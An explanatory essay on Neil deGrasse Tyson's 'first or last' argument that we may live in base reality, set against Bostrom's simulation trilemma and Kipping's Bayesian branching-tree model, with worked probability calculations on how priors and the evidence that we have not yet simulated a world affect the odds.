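# Neil deGrasse Tyson's argument that we may be in base reality because we cannot yet simulate worlds

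## Bostrom's simulation argument

Some people think that our world, ourselves included, may be the output of a computer program running in another world. ("World" here means one reality, simulated or not, as its inhabitants find it.) That other world might itself be simulated in a further one. If the chain ends, it ends in base reality, the one world that no other world simulates. People have long doubted whether things are as they seem. Plato imagined prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall, and Descartes imagined a deceiving demon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) began the modern debate. In 2020, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, host of the StarTalk podcast, gave a reply that makes sense only if you know Bostrom's argument.

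Bostrom calls a civilisation posthuman once it has acquired most of the technology that we can already show to be physically possible. Such a civilisation could run ancestor simulations: simulations of earlier people, detailed enough that those people are conscious and cannot tell that they live in a simulation. Bostrom argues that at least one of three propositions is true. In the plain wording of Bostrom's *The Simulation Argument* (2009), they are roughly these:

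1. Almost all civilisations at our level of development die out before they become posthuman.
2. Almost all posthuman civilisations lose interest in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

This claim is Bostrom's trilemma. He argues that if the first two propositions are false, a fair number of civilisations become posthuman and a fair number of those run simulations. Each of those can run a great many, so simulated people far outnumber unsimulated people.

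The argument concludes only that at least one proposition is true, so a reader can accept it and still believe that we live in base reality. Harris takes a similar position in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, arguing for the second proposition. Harris reasons that a civilisation unsure whether it is simulated has reason to fear running its own simulations, because they might overload the computer it depends on or prompt whoever controls that computer to switch it off.

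### What the argument assumes

Bostrom borrows one assumption from the philosophy of mind, called substrate-independence, which holds that consciousness depends on what a system computes and not on the material that does the computing. His argument needs only a weak form of it, that a computer which copied the workings of a human brain in fine detail, say synapse by synapse, would in fact have experiences. The simulated person need not behave like a human in every situation, and the link between computation and consciousness need not be a necessary truth. Bostrom describes this weak form as widely accepted. He concedes that the general thesis is not entirely uncontroversial but takes it as given.

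Bostrom's argument depends on the assumption that computers can be conscious. If no computer can be, posthuman civilisations could simulate their history as often as they liked without anybody living in the simulations, and all three propositions could be false.

The other main assumption is that a posthuman civilisation could have enough computing power to simulate human minds on a large scale. Bostrom estimates that a human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, and that simulating the mental life of everyone in human history would take roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second. It could therefore simulate all of human mental history in one second using less than a millionth of its capacity, and a posthuman civilisation might build many such computers.

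These figures cover brains and leave out most of the physical universe. Bostrom supposes that the program would fill in distant stars or the inside of a rock only as far as somebody looked. In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza objected that simulating a world would take too much computing power. The commentary *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* recounts his calculation that even a coarse simulation of the Earth would take geological ages to get through one second of history on the most powerful computer that physics allows. Bostrom's *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) answers that a simulation has to convince its inhabitants but need not be complete. This answers Vazza's totals, but not the harder question of how much computation it would take to keep the experiences of billions of people consistent when some of them are physicists with good instruments. Vazza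 expects that amount to climb quickly, though according to the same commentary he asserts this without calculating it.

We learned what computers can do by studying this world, and if this world is a simulation, its physics may be a poor guide to the world outside. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, objects that Bostrom has to trust our evidence about the physical limits of computation while being sceptical elsewhere. Bostrom answers objections of this type by saying that if we are not in a simulation, the evidence is sound and the argument holds. If we are in one, he counts the third proposition as true anyway. His reasoning in the second case is less rigorous, since our living in a simulation would not by itself show that almost everyone like us does.

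### The formula

Bostrom turns the argument into a short calculation. Let f_P be the share of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, f_I the share of posthuman civilisations that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations each of those civilisations runs. Let H be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman.

An average civilisation then contains H unsimulated people from its early period. It also gives rise, on average, to f_P × f_I × N × H simulated people, because each simulation replays the whole early period. To get the simulated share, divide the simulated people by the total. H appears in every term and cancels, which leaves:

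simulated share = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Suppose only 1% of civilisations become posthuman, only 1% of those run ancestor simulations, and each of these runs a million. Then f_P × f_I × N = 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and the simulated share is 100/101, or about 99%. Equivalently, out of 10,000 civilisations, 100 become posthuman, and one of those produces a million simulated histories, compared with 10,000 original ones.

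Simulated people are in the minority only if f_P × f_I × N is less than 1. If N is a million, f_P × f_I must be below one in a million. Bostrom thinks N would be extremely large, so one of the three propositions must hold, namely that f_P is close to zero, that f_I is close to zero, or that the simulated share is close to one.

A later objection depends on exactly who is in this count. H includes only individuals who lived in a civilisation before it reached a posthuman stage, which is narrower than Bostrom's description of the result as the share of all observers with "human-type experiences" suggests. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) confirm this in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, where they write that ancestor simulations "only cover the pre-posthuman phase". Everyone in the count, simulated or not, therefore belongs to a civilisation that cannot yet run ancestor simulations.

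Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki wrote their paper to correct a mistake in the formula. H is an average over all civilisations, but those that run simulations may have had much smaller early populations than the rest. Suppose a universe has two civilisations. One dies out after 900 billion people have lived in it, and the other becomes posthuman after 100 billion and runs one simulation of its past. Since half of the civilisations become posthuman and the average number of simulations per posthuman civilisation is one, the formula gives a simulated share of one third. The true share is 100 billion out of 1,100 billion, or about 9%.

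Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. One assumes that the early populations of the two kinds of civilisation do not differ by an astronomical factor. They show that the trilemma holds even with a factor of a million, if N is large enough. If simulating civilisations had 100 billion early people each, the others would need an average of more than 100 million billion to exceed that factor. A steady population of 20 billion would take some 100 million years to produce that many.

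The other repair uses what we know about our own place in history. It ranks everyone by how close their birth was to the making of the first one-megahertz processor. Each history contains at most one person with the rank of one billion. Someone who knows they have this rank can therefore compare numbers of histories instead of numbers of people, so a long-lived civilisation no longer counts for more than a short-lived one. This repair requires that we have no other information from which we could tell that we are not in a simulation.

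### From a share of people to a probability

Bostrom's formula gives the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations. To get from "most people like us live in simulations" to "we probably do", he needs a rule that connects fractions with degrees of belief. His rule is that if the fraction is x, and we know nothing that makes our own experiences more or less likely than other people's to be simulated, then our degree of belief that we live in a simulation should be x.

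Bostrom defends the rule with an example from genetics. Suppose that x% of people carry a certain sequence in their so-called junk DNA, that the sequence has no noticeable effects, and that you have never had your genome read. It is then sensible to think you have an x% chance of carrying it, even though your mind and life differ from everyone else's. Bostrom also appeals to betting. If almost everyone lives in a simulation and everyone bets on living in one, almost everyone wins.

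The rule is a restricted case of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all possibilities when nothing favours one over another. A well-known weakness of the general principle is that its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Bostrom calls the restricted version "bland" because it covers only uncertainty about which of many people one is. It does not justify assigning equal probabilities to rival theories about what the world contains, so it does not help one choose among the three propositions.

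It also no longer applies once we have relevant information. Someone who has had the gene test should go by the result rather than the population average.

### How likely each proposition is

The best-known popular version of the argument leaves out the choice among Bostrom's propositions. At a conference in 2016, the entrepreneur Elon Musk observed that video games had gone from *Pong*, two rectangles and a dot, to photorealistic worlds in 40 years. He argued that, given any rate of improvement, games will become indistinguishable from reality (quoted in Snopes, 2017). Because billions of devices will be able to run them, he put the odds that we are in base reality at "one in billions". He added that either we will create such simulations or civilisation will end, and called these "the two options".

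Those options correspond to Bostrom's first and third propositions. Musk did not consider the second, in which a civilisation survives and could run ancestor simulations but does not. His argument also depends on the assumption about consciousness, because a game that fools its player does not necessarily have conscious characters. For the odds of base reality to be one in a billion, practically every civilisation has to become posthuman and run simulations, which is a stronger condition than the first two propositions being false. If N is a billion and both shares are 1%, the formula puts the odds at about one in 100,000.

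Musk also has to be certain of this. Anyone who allows a 1% chance that nobody ever runs an ancestor simulation must give base reality a probability of at least 1%, which is ten million times Musk's figure. The astronomer David Kipping raised the same objection in Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?*, saying that Musk is right if the first two propositions are false, but asking, "How can you assume that?" Musk has since sounded less sure. In 2025 he called the probability that we live in a simulation "pretty high", as Outlook Business' *Elon Musk on Kamath's WTF Podcast* reported, and by October 2026 he put it at 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (2026).

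In 2003 Bostrom recommended spreading one's belief roughly evenly over the three propositions, because we know too little to favour any of them. That makes it about one third likely that we live in a simulation. In *Why Make a Matrix?* (2005), Bostrom gave a lower figure, "something like 20%". Harris notes that the philosopher David Chalmers has suggested about 25%. Bostrom now declines to give a number, speaks only of a "substantial probability", and says that many people who find one of the three propositions obvious are overconfident. Press reports nevertheless often credit Bostrom with Musk's view. An article in The Conversation, for instance, has Bostrom drawing "the same conclusion in 2003".

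These numbers are judgements and don't follow from the formula. An even split relies on the general principle of indifference, whose results depend on how the possibilities are divided. Splitting evenly among three propositions gives each a probability of one third. Kipping later merged the first two propositions into one, so he started with one half for each. When Scientific American asked about those halves, Bostrom called this use of the principle "rather shaky" and said one could get any result one wished by dividing the possibilities in other ways.

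A probability that one holds before taking some piece of evidence into account is a prior. Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising it. Say that box A holds ten white balls, and box B holds one white ball and nine black ones. Someone tosses a coin to pick a box, draws a ball from it without showing you which box it was, and the ball is white. The prior for each box is 1/2. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true, so the likelihood of a white ball is 1 for box A and 1/10 for box B. The revised probability, or posterior, for box A is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of the same product for both boxes:

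(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/10) = 10/11, or about 91%

If both boxes had held only white balls, the draw would have left the probability of each box at 1/2, because evidence that is equally likely under every hypothesis does not change their probabilities. Tyson's evidence, which everybody has, is that our civilisation has not yet simulated a world. How strongly this supports his reply depends on how much more likely it is in base reality than in a simulation.

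## Tyson's argument: the first world or the last

Tyson was at first sympathetic to the idea that we live in a simulation. In April 2016 he moderated a public debate on the subject at the American Museum of Natural History in New York, where he directs the planetarium. According to Scientific American, he put the odds at 50-50 but also said, "I think the likelihood may be very high." His reasoning, which had little to do with Bostrom's simulation argument, began with the fact that humans and chimpanzees share more than 98% of their DNA yet differ greatly in intelligence. He imagined a being as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, which might have made our world for its own entertainment. This comparison makes a simulator easier to imagine, but it gives us nothing to count, so we can't use it to work out the odds. The physicist Lisa Randall, one of the panellists, put the odds at "effectively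 zero" and objected that even the statistical case for simulation lacked "well-defined probabilities".

By October 2018 Tyson had raised his estimate slightly. He told NBC News that he gave the idea "better than 50-50 odds" and that he could find no strong argument against it.

On 17 March 2020, StarTalk released a video in which Tyson explained an argument that had made him more doubtful that we live in a simulation. He credited it to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, a friend from his years at Princeton. The argument brought his estimate back down to even odds.

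Some accounts trace Tyson's view to Kipping, but Kipping's paper came out in August 2020, five months after the video. The mistake is easy to make because Scientific American's article on Kipping's analysis that October opened with Tyson explaining the simulation argument on StarTalk, then gave Kipping's nearly even odds, and did not mention Gott. Kipping has also been a guest on StarTalk, but to discuss exomoons and the search for planets.

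### The argument in steps

Tyson pictures a chain of worlds. Base reality simulates a world, the people in that world eventually build powerful computers and simulate another, and so on down. His argument then runs as follows:

1. If we know nothing about our place in the chain, we should treat it as the spot where a randomly thrown dart lands. In a long chain, that is almost certainly somewhere in the middle.
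2. Every world in the middle has simulated a world of its own.
3. Our world has not.
4. Our world is therefore either the first, which has not simulated anything yet, or the last.
5. The odds that we live in base reality are therefore 50-50.

The dart illustrates the popular case for simulation, in which we would need extraordinary luck to be in base reality. Anyone who accepts that case should take Tyson's reply seriously, because it uses the same chain and adds only the undisputed fact that we cannot yet simulate worlds. If every world in the middle simulates another, a world that does not must be either the first or the last. This raises the odds that we are in base reality from Musk's one in billions to one in two. The argument as Tyson gave it in 2020 goes no further, though people sometimes report him as concluding that we probably live in base reality.

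### Tyson puts it to Bostrom

In December 2021, Tyson put the argument to Bostrom on StarTalk, which has since reissued the conversation as *Cosmic Queries* (2025). Tyson began by apologising for having "mildly butchered" Bostrom's reasoning in public. He said he had assumed that every simulated world would eventually become able to simulate worlds itself. In that case, we are either the original world, which has not simulated anyone yet, or the last simulated one, "still working our way towards the power of simulating ourselves". He thought this gave us "a lot better odds" of being the original than a random pick from all the worlds that can simulate, but he gave no figure.

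Tyson also compared ancestor simulations to films about Spartacus or Cleopatra, which use a technology their characters never had. He pointed out that few films are set in the time before film, so perhaps few simulations would be about people who cannot yet simulate worlds.

Bostrom supposed, for the sake of argument, that most simulations would show advanced societies like the simulators' own. But we do not live in such a society, since we see no starships and are not running any simulations. We can therefore rule out being posthumans, simulated or not. That leaves the people at our stage in original history and the simulated people at our stage. If the first two propositions of the trilemma are false, Bostrom said, the simulated ones would still "vastly outnumber the original ones".

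Tyson and Bostrom both start from the fact that we do not run simulations. Tyson uses it to exclude most of the worlds in the chain, while Bostrom uses it to exclude most of the people in those worlds and then compares how many of the remaining people are simulated and how many are not.

Tyson has kept returning to the subject. In February 2026, he discussed simulation on Mayim Bialik's Breakdown, in *Are We Smart Enough to Understand the Universe?* (2026). In March, a question about Google's quantum chip led Tyson, Nice and O'Reilly (2026) to discuss signs that might reveal a simulation, in the StarTalk episode *Our Burning Questions*.

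### Gott's Copernican principle

Gott is known for reasoning that resembles the dart. In 1993 he published *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects* in *Nature*. The Copernican principle holds that, without other information, we should expect our location to be ordinary, because there are many ordinary places for an observer to be and few special ones.

In StarTalk's *A Cosmic Conversation with J. Richard Gott III*, Gott tells Tyson how well the principle has served astronomers. In the 17th century Christiaan Huygens assumed that the Sun was an ordinary star and that Sirius was just as bright, and so worked out the distance to Sirius to within a factor of 20. When Edwin Hubble found that the other galaxies are moving away from us, astronomers assumed that observers in every galaxy see the same thing, rather than that we are at the centre. George Gamow's students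 used the resulting theory of the expanding universe to predict that the big bang had left behind radiation with a temperature of about five degrees above absolute zero; the measured value is 2.7.

Gott's 1993 paper came ten years before Bostrom's, and its examples concern aliens and space colonies. The physicist Enrico Fermi had asked why we see no sign of alien civilisations in a galaxy old enough for them to have spread everywhere. Gott answers that a good share of all intelligent observers must still live on their home planets. If most of them lived in colonies, he asks, "why aren't you one of them?"

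Gott applies the same reasoning to our future. If the galaxy has a billion habitable planets and humans will one day settle them all, we are living on the first of a billion, and Gott puts the odds against that at a billion to one. If humans will live on only two planets, Earth and Mars, he puts the chance that we would be living on the first at 50%.

Strictly, that 50% is a likelihood, the probability that we would find ourselves on the first planet if humans were to settle two planets with equal populations. If staying on one planet and settling two each have a prior of 1/2, Bayes' theorem gives the two-planet future a probability of (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1), or one third. With a billion planets instead of two, the same even priors give a probability of about one in a billion, almost identical to the likelihood.

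Gott's reasoning about planets also applies to worlds in a chain of simulations. He treats the fact that we live on our home planet as evidence that no galactic empire exists. In a long chain, most worlds have simulated another, so the fact that we haven't is likewise evidence that no long chain exists. Tyson uses this fact to work out where in the chain we are, but not to ask whether there is a chain.

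### Are the two ends equally likely?

Having two options left does not make them equally likely. A lottery ticket will either win or lose, but it is much more likely to lose.

Tyson's two options also do not belong to the same chain. In a completed chain of ten worlds, the first has simulated the second, so it does not match ours, which as far as we know has not simulated any world with conscious beings. Only the tenth world fits. If ours is instead a first world that has not simulated any others, there are no simulated worlds below it yet. Tyson's options are therefore two different theories about what exists: either ours is the only world so far, or it is the last in a whole chain.

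So the 50-50 comes from giving the two theories equal probability, which Bostrom's "bland" principle does not justify, and not from counting worlds. If we knew that the chain existed, it would have only one childless world, and that world would be simulated. Bostrom's complaint about Kipping's even priors, that one can get any result by dividing up the possibilities differently, applies here too. If a chain could have any length up to ten worlds, we might be the only world, the last of two, and so on up to the last of ten. If these ten options are equally likely, the probability that we are in base reality is 10%.

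### A chain of ten worlds

A better method is to choose the priors explicitly and then work out how strongly the evidence favours each theory. Suppose there are only two possibilities, each with a prior of 1/2. Either there is one world, which never simulates another, or there is a chain of ten worlds, of which only the last cannot simulate another.

If there is only one world, we are certain to find ourselves in a childless one, so the likelihood of our evidence is 1. If there are ten, we could be in any of them with equal probability. Only one is childless, so the likelihood is 1/10. The probability that there is only one world is then:

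(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/10) = 10/11, or about 91%

The calculation is the same as for the two boxes of balls, with childless worlds as the white balls. The remaining 1/11 is the probability that we live in the tenth world of the chain, so the probability that we live in base reality is about 91%. On this model, the argument is much stronger than Tyson says.

For a chain of n worlds the result is n/(n + 1), so longer chains make base reality more likely:

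| Worlds in the chain | Probability of base reality before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 10 | 55% | 91% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 99% |

The starting figures are above 50% because the chain has a base reality too. With ten worlds in the chain, we begin with a 50% chance of being in the only world and a 5% chance of being in the first world of the chain, for a total of 55%.

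In a chain of two worlds, our inability to simulate worlds makes base reality *less* likely. It excludes only the first world, which is base reality and has already simulated the second. In a chain of three or more, it also excludes the simulated worlds in the middle. The argument gets its strength from excluding those middle worlds, as Tyson's dart suggests it should.

We are ten times as likely to find ourselves in a world that has not simulated another if there is one world as we are if there are ten. To end at Tyson's even odds, we would therefore have to begin by thinking the chain ten times as likely as the single world. Someone who finds Musk convincing might well begin there. But then the 50-50 comes from weighing a strong belief in the chain against strong evidence for a single world, and does not follow from having two options left.

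The 91% depends just as much on its priors. If each of the ten possible lengths, from a single world to a chain of ten, has a prior of 1/10, the probability that we are in base reality starts at about 29% and rises only to about 34%. The rise is small because the nine chains together began with 90% of the probability, and the evidence counts heavily against the longest of them but much less against chains of two or three worlds.

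The model's result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that each world runs a single simulation, which is why a chain of ten has nine worlds with simulations below them and only one without. If each world ran many, worlds without simulations could be the majority even in a universe full of simulations, and our inability to simulate worlds would be little evidence against such a universe. Kipping's calculation with branching simulations allows for this.

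The other assumption is that a world which has not simulated anything never will. The model sorts worlds by their whole histories, so the first nine count as simulating worlds throughout. But each of them must have had a period before its first simulation when its inhabitants could have said, as we do, that they had not simulated a world. We know only that our world has not simulated another yet, whereas 1/10 is the likelihood that a world never does. Tyson's own description of the last world to Bostrom, as still working towards the power to simulate, also means only that it has not simulated a world yet.

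## Kipping's calculation with branching simulations

A civilisation that can run one simulation can probably run many, so if simulated worlds exist, they are more likely to form a branching tree than Tyson's single chain. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, used such a tree to calculate the odds that we are in base reality. The journal *Universe* received the paper on 24 June 2020 and published it on 3 August. Kipping cites Gott's 1993 paper on the Copernican principle but does not cite Tyson.

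Kipping was answering Musk, who had put the chance that we live in base reality at "one in billions." Musk took it for granted that simulated worlds exist, and Kipping wanted the calculation to include our uncertainty about whether they do.

### Two hypotheses instead of three propositions

Kipping merges the first two propositions of Bostrom's trilemma because under both, nobody makes simulated worlds with conscious beings in them. He calls the merged proposition the physical hypothesis. Under the simulation hypothesis, base reality exists and its inhabitants do make such worlds. We could be living in base reality even if the simulation hypothesis is true, since base reality is one of the worlds in the tree. Kipping gives each hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2.

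The merger changes what Bostrom claimed. Under his first two propositions, *almost* no civilisations run ancestor simulations, while under the physical hypothesis none do. Suppose that base reality contains a million civilisations and only one of them runs simulations, of which there are ten. Simulated people would then be very rare, which is consistent with Bostrom's first two propositions, but the physical hypothesis would be false. Kipping's model leaves out this case because it has only one civilisation in base reality.

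### How the tree grows

Base reality is layer 1 of the tree. Its inhabitants run λ simulations, which form layer 2. Each of these simulated worlds has a probability p of running λ simulations of its own, which go into layer 3, and so on. Each layer g after the first therefore contains p^(g−2) × λ^(g−1) worlds.

The tree has to end somewhere because every simulation in it ultimately runs on computers in base reality, whose power Kipping takes to be finite. If base reality divides its power among ten simulations, each gets a tenth at most, and if each of those does the same, a world in layer 3 gets a hundredth at most. At some depth, the inhabitants no longer have enough power to simulate conscious beings, although they may still write impressive programs. The worlds in this bottom layer are all childless, meaning they have produced no simulated worlds with conscious beings. Kipping calls such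 worlds "nulliparous", the medical term for a woman who has never given birth.

Kipping deliberately keeps the model simple. Every simulating world runs the same number of simulations, and λ and p are the same in every layer. He points out that λ and p need not fall as computing power runs short, because the lower worlds could be smaller or less detailed instead, and he thinks we know too little to justify a more elaborate model. He also counts all the worlds that will ever exist, because time inside a simulation can run faster or slower than time outside, or stop.

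### A tree of 1,111 worlds

Suppose that each simulating world runs ten simulations (λ = 10), that every world with enough computing power does so (p = 1), and that the tree has four layers. The number of worlds is:

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111

The 1,000 worlds in the bottom layer are childless, and the other 111 all run simulations.

First, leave aside the fact that we have not simulated a world. If the physical hypothesis is true, we are certainly in base reality. If the simulation hypothesis is true, we have a 1 in 1,111 chance of being there. Weighting each answer by the probability of its hypothesis, which statisticians call Bayesian model averaging, gives:

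1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/1,111 = 1/2 + 1/2,222, or about 50.05%

With N simulated worlds, the probability that we are in base reality is 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1)). This is always above one half because the tree, like the chain, includes a base reality. The calculation also assumes that our existence is equally likely under both hypotheses, even though one has 1,111 times as many worlds for us to exist in. Some rules for counting observers contradict that assumption.

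Now add the fact that our world is childless. The likelihood of this is 1 under the physical hypothesis and 1,000/1,111, or about 90%, under the simulation hypothesis. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the physical hypothesis becomes:

(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1,000/1,111) = 1/(1 + 1,000/1,111), or about 52.6%

This is also the probability that we live in base reality. If the tree exists, the people in its base reality have simulated ten worlds. We have simulated none, so we cannot be among those people.

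The depth of the tree hardly affects this result. Every simulating world accounts for λ simulated ones, so about one world in λ runs simulations and the rest are childless. As the tree gets deeper, the childless share approaches 1 − 1/λ, and the probability of base reality approaches:

1/(2 − 1/λ)

For λ = 10 this is again about 52.6%, and for a million simulations per world it is about 50.00003%. Neither figure depends on the probability p. If only half of the simulated worlds above the bottom layer run simulations, the four layers contain 1, 10, 50 and 250 worlds. Of these 311 worlds, 31 run simulations and 280 do not, so the share that run none is still about 90%. The reasoning also holds if some worlds run more simulations than others, as long as λ is the average for the worlds that run any, so Kipping's simplification on that point does not affect the result here.

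Both formulas give base reality a probability above 50%, and the abstract of Kipping's paper likewise puts the probability that we are simulated below 50%. But in the paper's closing discussion, Kipping writes the reverse, that base reality is "still not the favored outcome, with a probability less than 50%". This slip remains in the preprint he posted three weeks after publication. He evidently meant that base reality is favored, since his video about the paper is titled *Why You're Probably Not a Simulation* (Cool Worlds, 2020).

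### What branching does to Tyson's argument

Tyson's chain is the special case of this model in which λ and p are both 1. The next table keeps four layers, p = 1 and even priors, and varies only the number of simulations each world runs.

| Simulations per simulating world | Worlds in the tree | Childless worlds | Base reality, ignoring our childlessness | Base reality, counting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
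| 1 | 4 | 1 | 62.5% | 80% |
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 53.3% | 65.2% |
| 10 | 1,111 | 1,000 | 50.05% | 52.6% |
| 100 | 1,010,101 | 1,000,000 | 50.00005% | 50.25% |

In the chain, only one world in four is childless, so finding ourselves in a childless world is good evidence that the chain does not exist. In a tree with ten simulations per world, nine worlds in ten are childless, so finding ourselves in one is almost as likely if the tree exists as if it does not. This evidence favours the physical hypothesis by only 10 to 9, compared with 10 to 1 for a chain of ten worlds.

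Branching also changes where Tyson's dart is likely to land. In a long chain it almost always hits a middle world, so it is remarkable that ours does not look like one. In the tree of 1,111 worlds, it hits the bottom layer nine times out of ten, where there are a thousand "last worlds". If p is less than 1, the tree also has childless worlds that are neither first nor last. In the tree of 311 worlds, 30 simulated worlds above the bottom layer have the computing power to simulate others but never do, which contradicts Tyson's premise that every world in the middle has simulated another.

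Kipping and Tyson both arrive at roughly even odds, but for different reasons. Tyson's odds depend on our not having simulated a world. Kipping repeats his calculation without that fact, gets nearly the same answer, and concludes that the even odds come from weighing the two hypotheses against each other. If he instead assumes that the simulation hypothesis is true, the probability of base reality in our tree falls to 1 in 1,111, and with more simulations it soon approaches Musk's figure.

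Kipping says in *Can we know if our universe is a simulation?* that adding the fact that we have launched no simulation "barely affects the final outcome". That is right if simulating worlds each run many simulations, as Bostrom's estimates of computing power suggest they could. It would be wrong if they each ran only two, where the table shows a rise of 12 percentage points.

Bostrom also expects most worlds to be childless, but his reason has less to do with dividing up computing power than with simulators limiting its use. In his FAQ, he suggests that simulators would step in, or end the simulation, when a simulated civilisation began to use too much computing power. Unless base reality allows infinite computation, he says, most civilisations may then be "leaf nodes", simulated worlds that never run genuine simulations of their own. If he is right, most worlds in a universe full of simulations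 would be childless like ours, and our childlessness would be very weak evidence about whether we live in such a universe.

### If we ran such simulations ourselves

The evidence would be much stronger if we one day simulated a world with conscious beings. That would rule out the physical hypothesis, under which nobody ever does this. We would also know that our world is one of those that run simulations. The tree has 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 of those, and only one is base reality, so the probability that we are in base reality would fall from 52.6% to 1 in 111, or about 0.9%. Kipping's general formula is λ/N, which here is 10/1,110.

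Anyone who accepted that the tree has this shape would end up at 1 in 111, even if they had given the physical hypothesis a prior of 99%. Scientific American quotes Kipping as saying that the day we invent the technology would be "a very strange celebration of our genius". We might have trouble recognising that day, because the simulated beings would have to be conscious, and the magazine points out that people do not agree on what consciousness is.

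Bostrom (2003) had already drawn this conclusion. He wrote that running our own ancestor simulations would be strong evidence against the first two propositions, and that we would then have to conclude that we live in a simulation. Thomas (2024) disputes this inference in *Simulation Expectation*. In Kipping's model, the inference does require simulated worlds to run simulations too. If simulators always prevented this, the tree would have only two layers, and we could run simulations only if we lived in base reality.

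### The dispute over priors

Bostrom told Scientific American that Kipping's result does not conflict with the simulation argument. He accepts the result but objects to its prior of one half, which would fall to one third under an even split over Bostrom's three propositions.

Rerunning the tree shows how much depends on this. With a prior of 1/3 for the simulation hypothesis and 2/3 for the physical hypothesis, the probability of base reality is:

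(2/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1,000/1,111), or about 69%

The answer has risen by 16 percentage points, although the worlds and our evidence have not changed. The table below gives the results for this prior and three others.

| Prior for the simulation hypothesis | Base reality, ignoring our childlessness | Base reality, counting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 69.0% |
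| 50% | 50.05% | 52.6% |
| 90% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

Accounting for the fact that we have not yet simulated any worlds adds at most three percentage points in this table, while the choice of prior moves the answer from 11% to 91%. Someone who starts out almost sure that simulations exist, as Musk does, is still almost sure of living in one after this adjustment.

Kipping defends the even split as the default for someone with no data and no leanings either way, but he thinks it is too favorable to the simulation hypothesis. He appeals to Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simpler of two explanations if the evidence does not favor either. The simulation hypothesis requires worlds inside worlds and inhabitants who can never tell where they are, so he thinks its prior should be below one half. He does not say how far below, and he concedes that the penalty is hard to calculate because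 we do not know how many simulations are plausible or how to quantify each world's complexity.

He therefore treats 50% as an upper limit on the probability that we live in a simulation. This follows only if the prior for the simulation hypothesis is at most 50%, or very slightly more. The razor is his only reason for ruling out a higher prior. A reader who thinks that a long-lived civilisation would eventually run simulations can start with a prior of 90% without violating probability theory.

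The razor favours the physical hypothesis if one counts worlds, since it has far fewer of them, but the hypothesis also needs an explanation for why nobody ever simulates one. If civilisations survive and have the computing power, then, as Bostrom (2003) points out, practically all of them must develop in the same direction, so that they either no longer have any wealthy individuals who want to run an ancestor simulation or reliably stop such people from doing so. Extinction would also explain the absence of simulations, but almost every civilisation would have to die out before becoming posthuman. Kipping's version needs less of a coincidence, because his base reality has only one civilisation, which could easily die out or lose interest. With more civilisations, it is harder to believe that none of them ever runs a simulation.

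## Does not having simulated a world yet tell us where we are?

The main objection to Tyson's argument is that we may still simulate a world later. Even a middle world has early people, meaning people who live before their world's first simulation, and we could be among them.

The chain of ten shows how much this matters. As before, a single world that never simulates and a chain of ten each have a prior of 1/2. Suppose that all worlds have equal populations over their whole histories, and that half the people in each of the nine simulating worlds are early. Everyone in the tenth world can say "not yet", because it never simulates. The share of people in the chain who can say so is:

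(9 × 1/2 + 1) / 10 = 55%

Treating "not yet" as "never" made this share 10%. With 55%, Bayes' theorem gives the single world a probability of 1/(1 + 0.55), or about 64.5%, and the chain the other 35.5%. The chain also has a base reality, whose early people make up one eleventh of everyone in the chain who can say "not yet". Including them adds about 3 percentage points to the probability that we are in base reality, which brings it to about 68%, down from 91% with the 10% share.

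If we count only people who live before simulations, the observation that we haven't yet simulated a world is certain under both theories, so it favours neither. The probability that we are in base reality is then 55%, the same as the chain gives without the observation.

The realistic share of early people depends on what happens after a world runs its first simulation. If civilisations last so long afterwards that only one person in a hundred is early, the probability that we are in base reality is still about 90%. But simulators may prefer to stop a simulation when its inhabitants learn to run their own, as Jenkins speculated in a 2006 passage that Thomas quotes. In that case, nearly everyone in a simulation is early.

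One could defend Tyson's "first or last" by looking at the chain at a single moment. Every world except the newest has already simulated another, so a world that has not must be the newest, or last. But every world is the newest for a while, starting with base reality. If the chain eventually reaches ten worlds, ten groups of early people will each have lived in what was then the newest world, one group in base reality and the other nine in simulations.

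Bostrom answers a related objection, that we might be a very early generation and simulated people might not exist yet. He and Joe Rogan spent much of a 2019 podcast conversation on it. Bostrom agrees that this is possible, but by his betting argument, almost everyone who guessed that they were this early would be wrong. His answer assumes that simulated people will eventually far outnumber unsimulated people, so it won't persuade someone who doubts that simulated people will ever exist.

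### What Bostrom and Kipping count

Bostrom's formula counts only people who live before their civilisation becomes posthuman, so "we have not simulated yet" is true of everyone it counts. If a survey includes only smokers, the fact that a respondent smokes cannot help predict which of them will fall ill. Likewise, the fact that we have not simulated a world cannot help distinguish the simulated people in Bostrom's count from the unsimulated ones. Anyone who accepts the formula and then adds Tyson's observation is using the same evidence twice.

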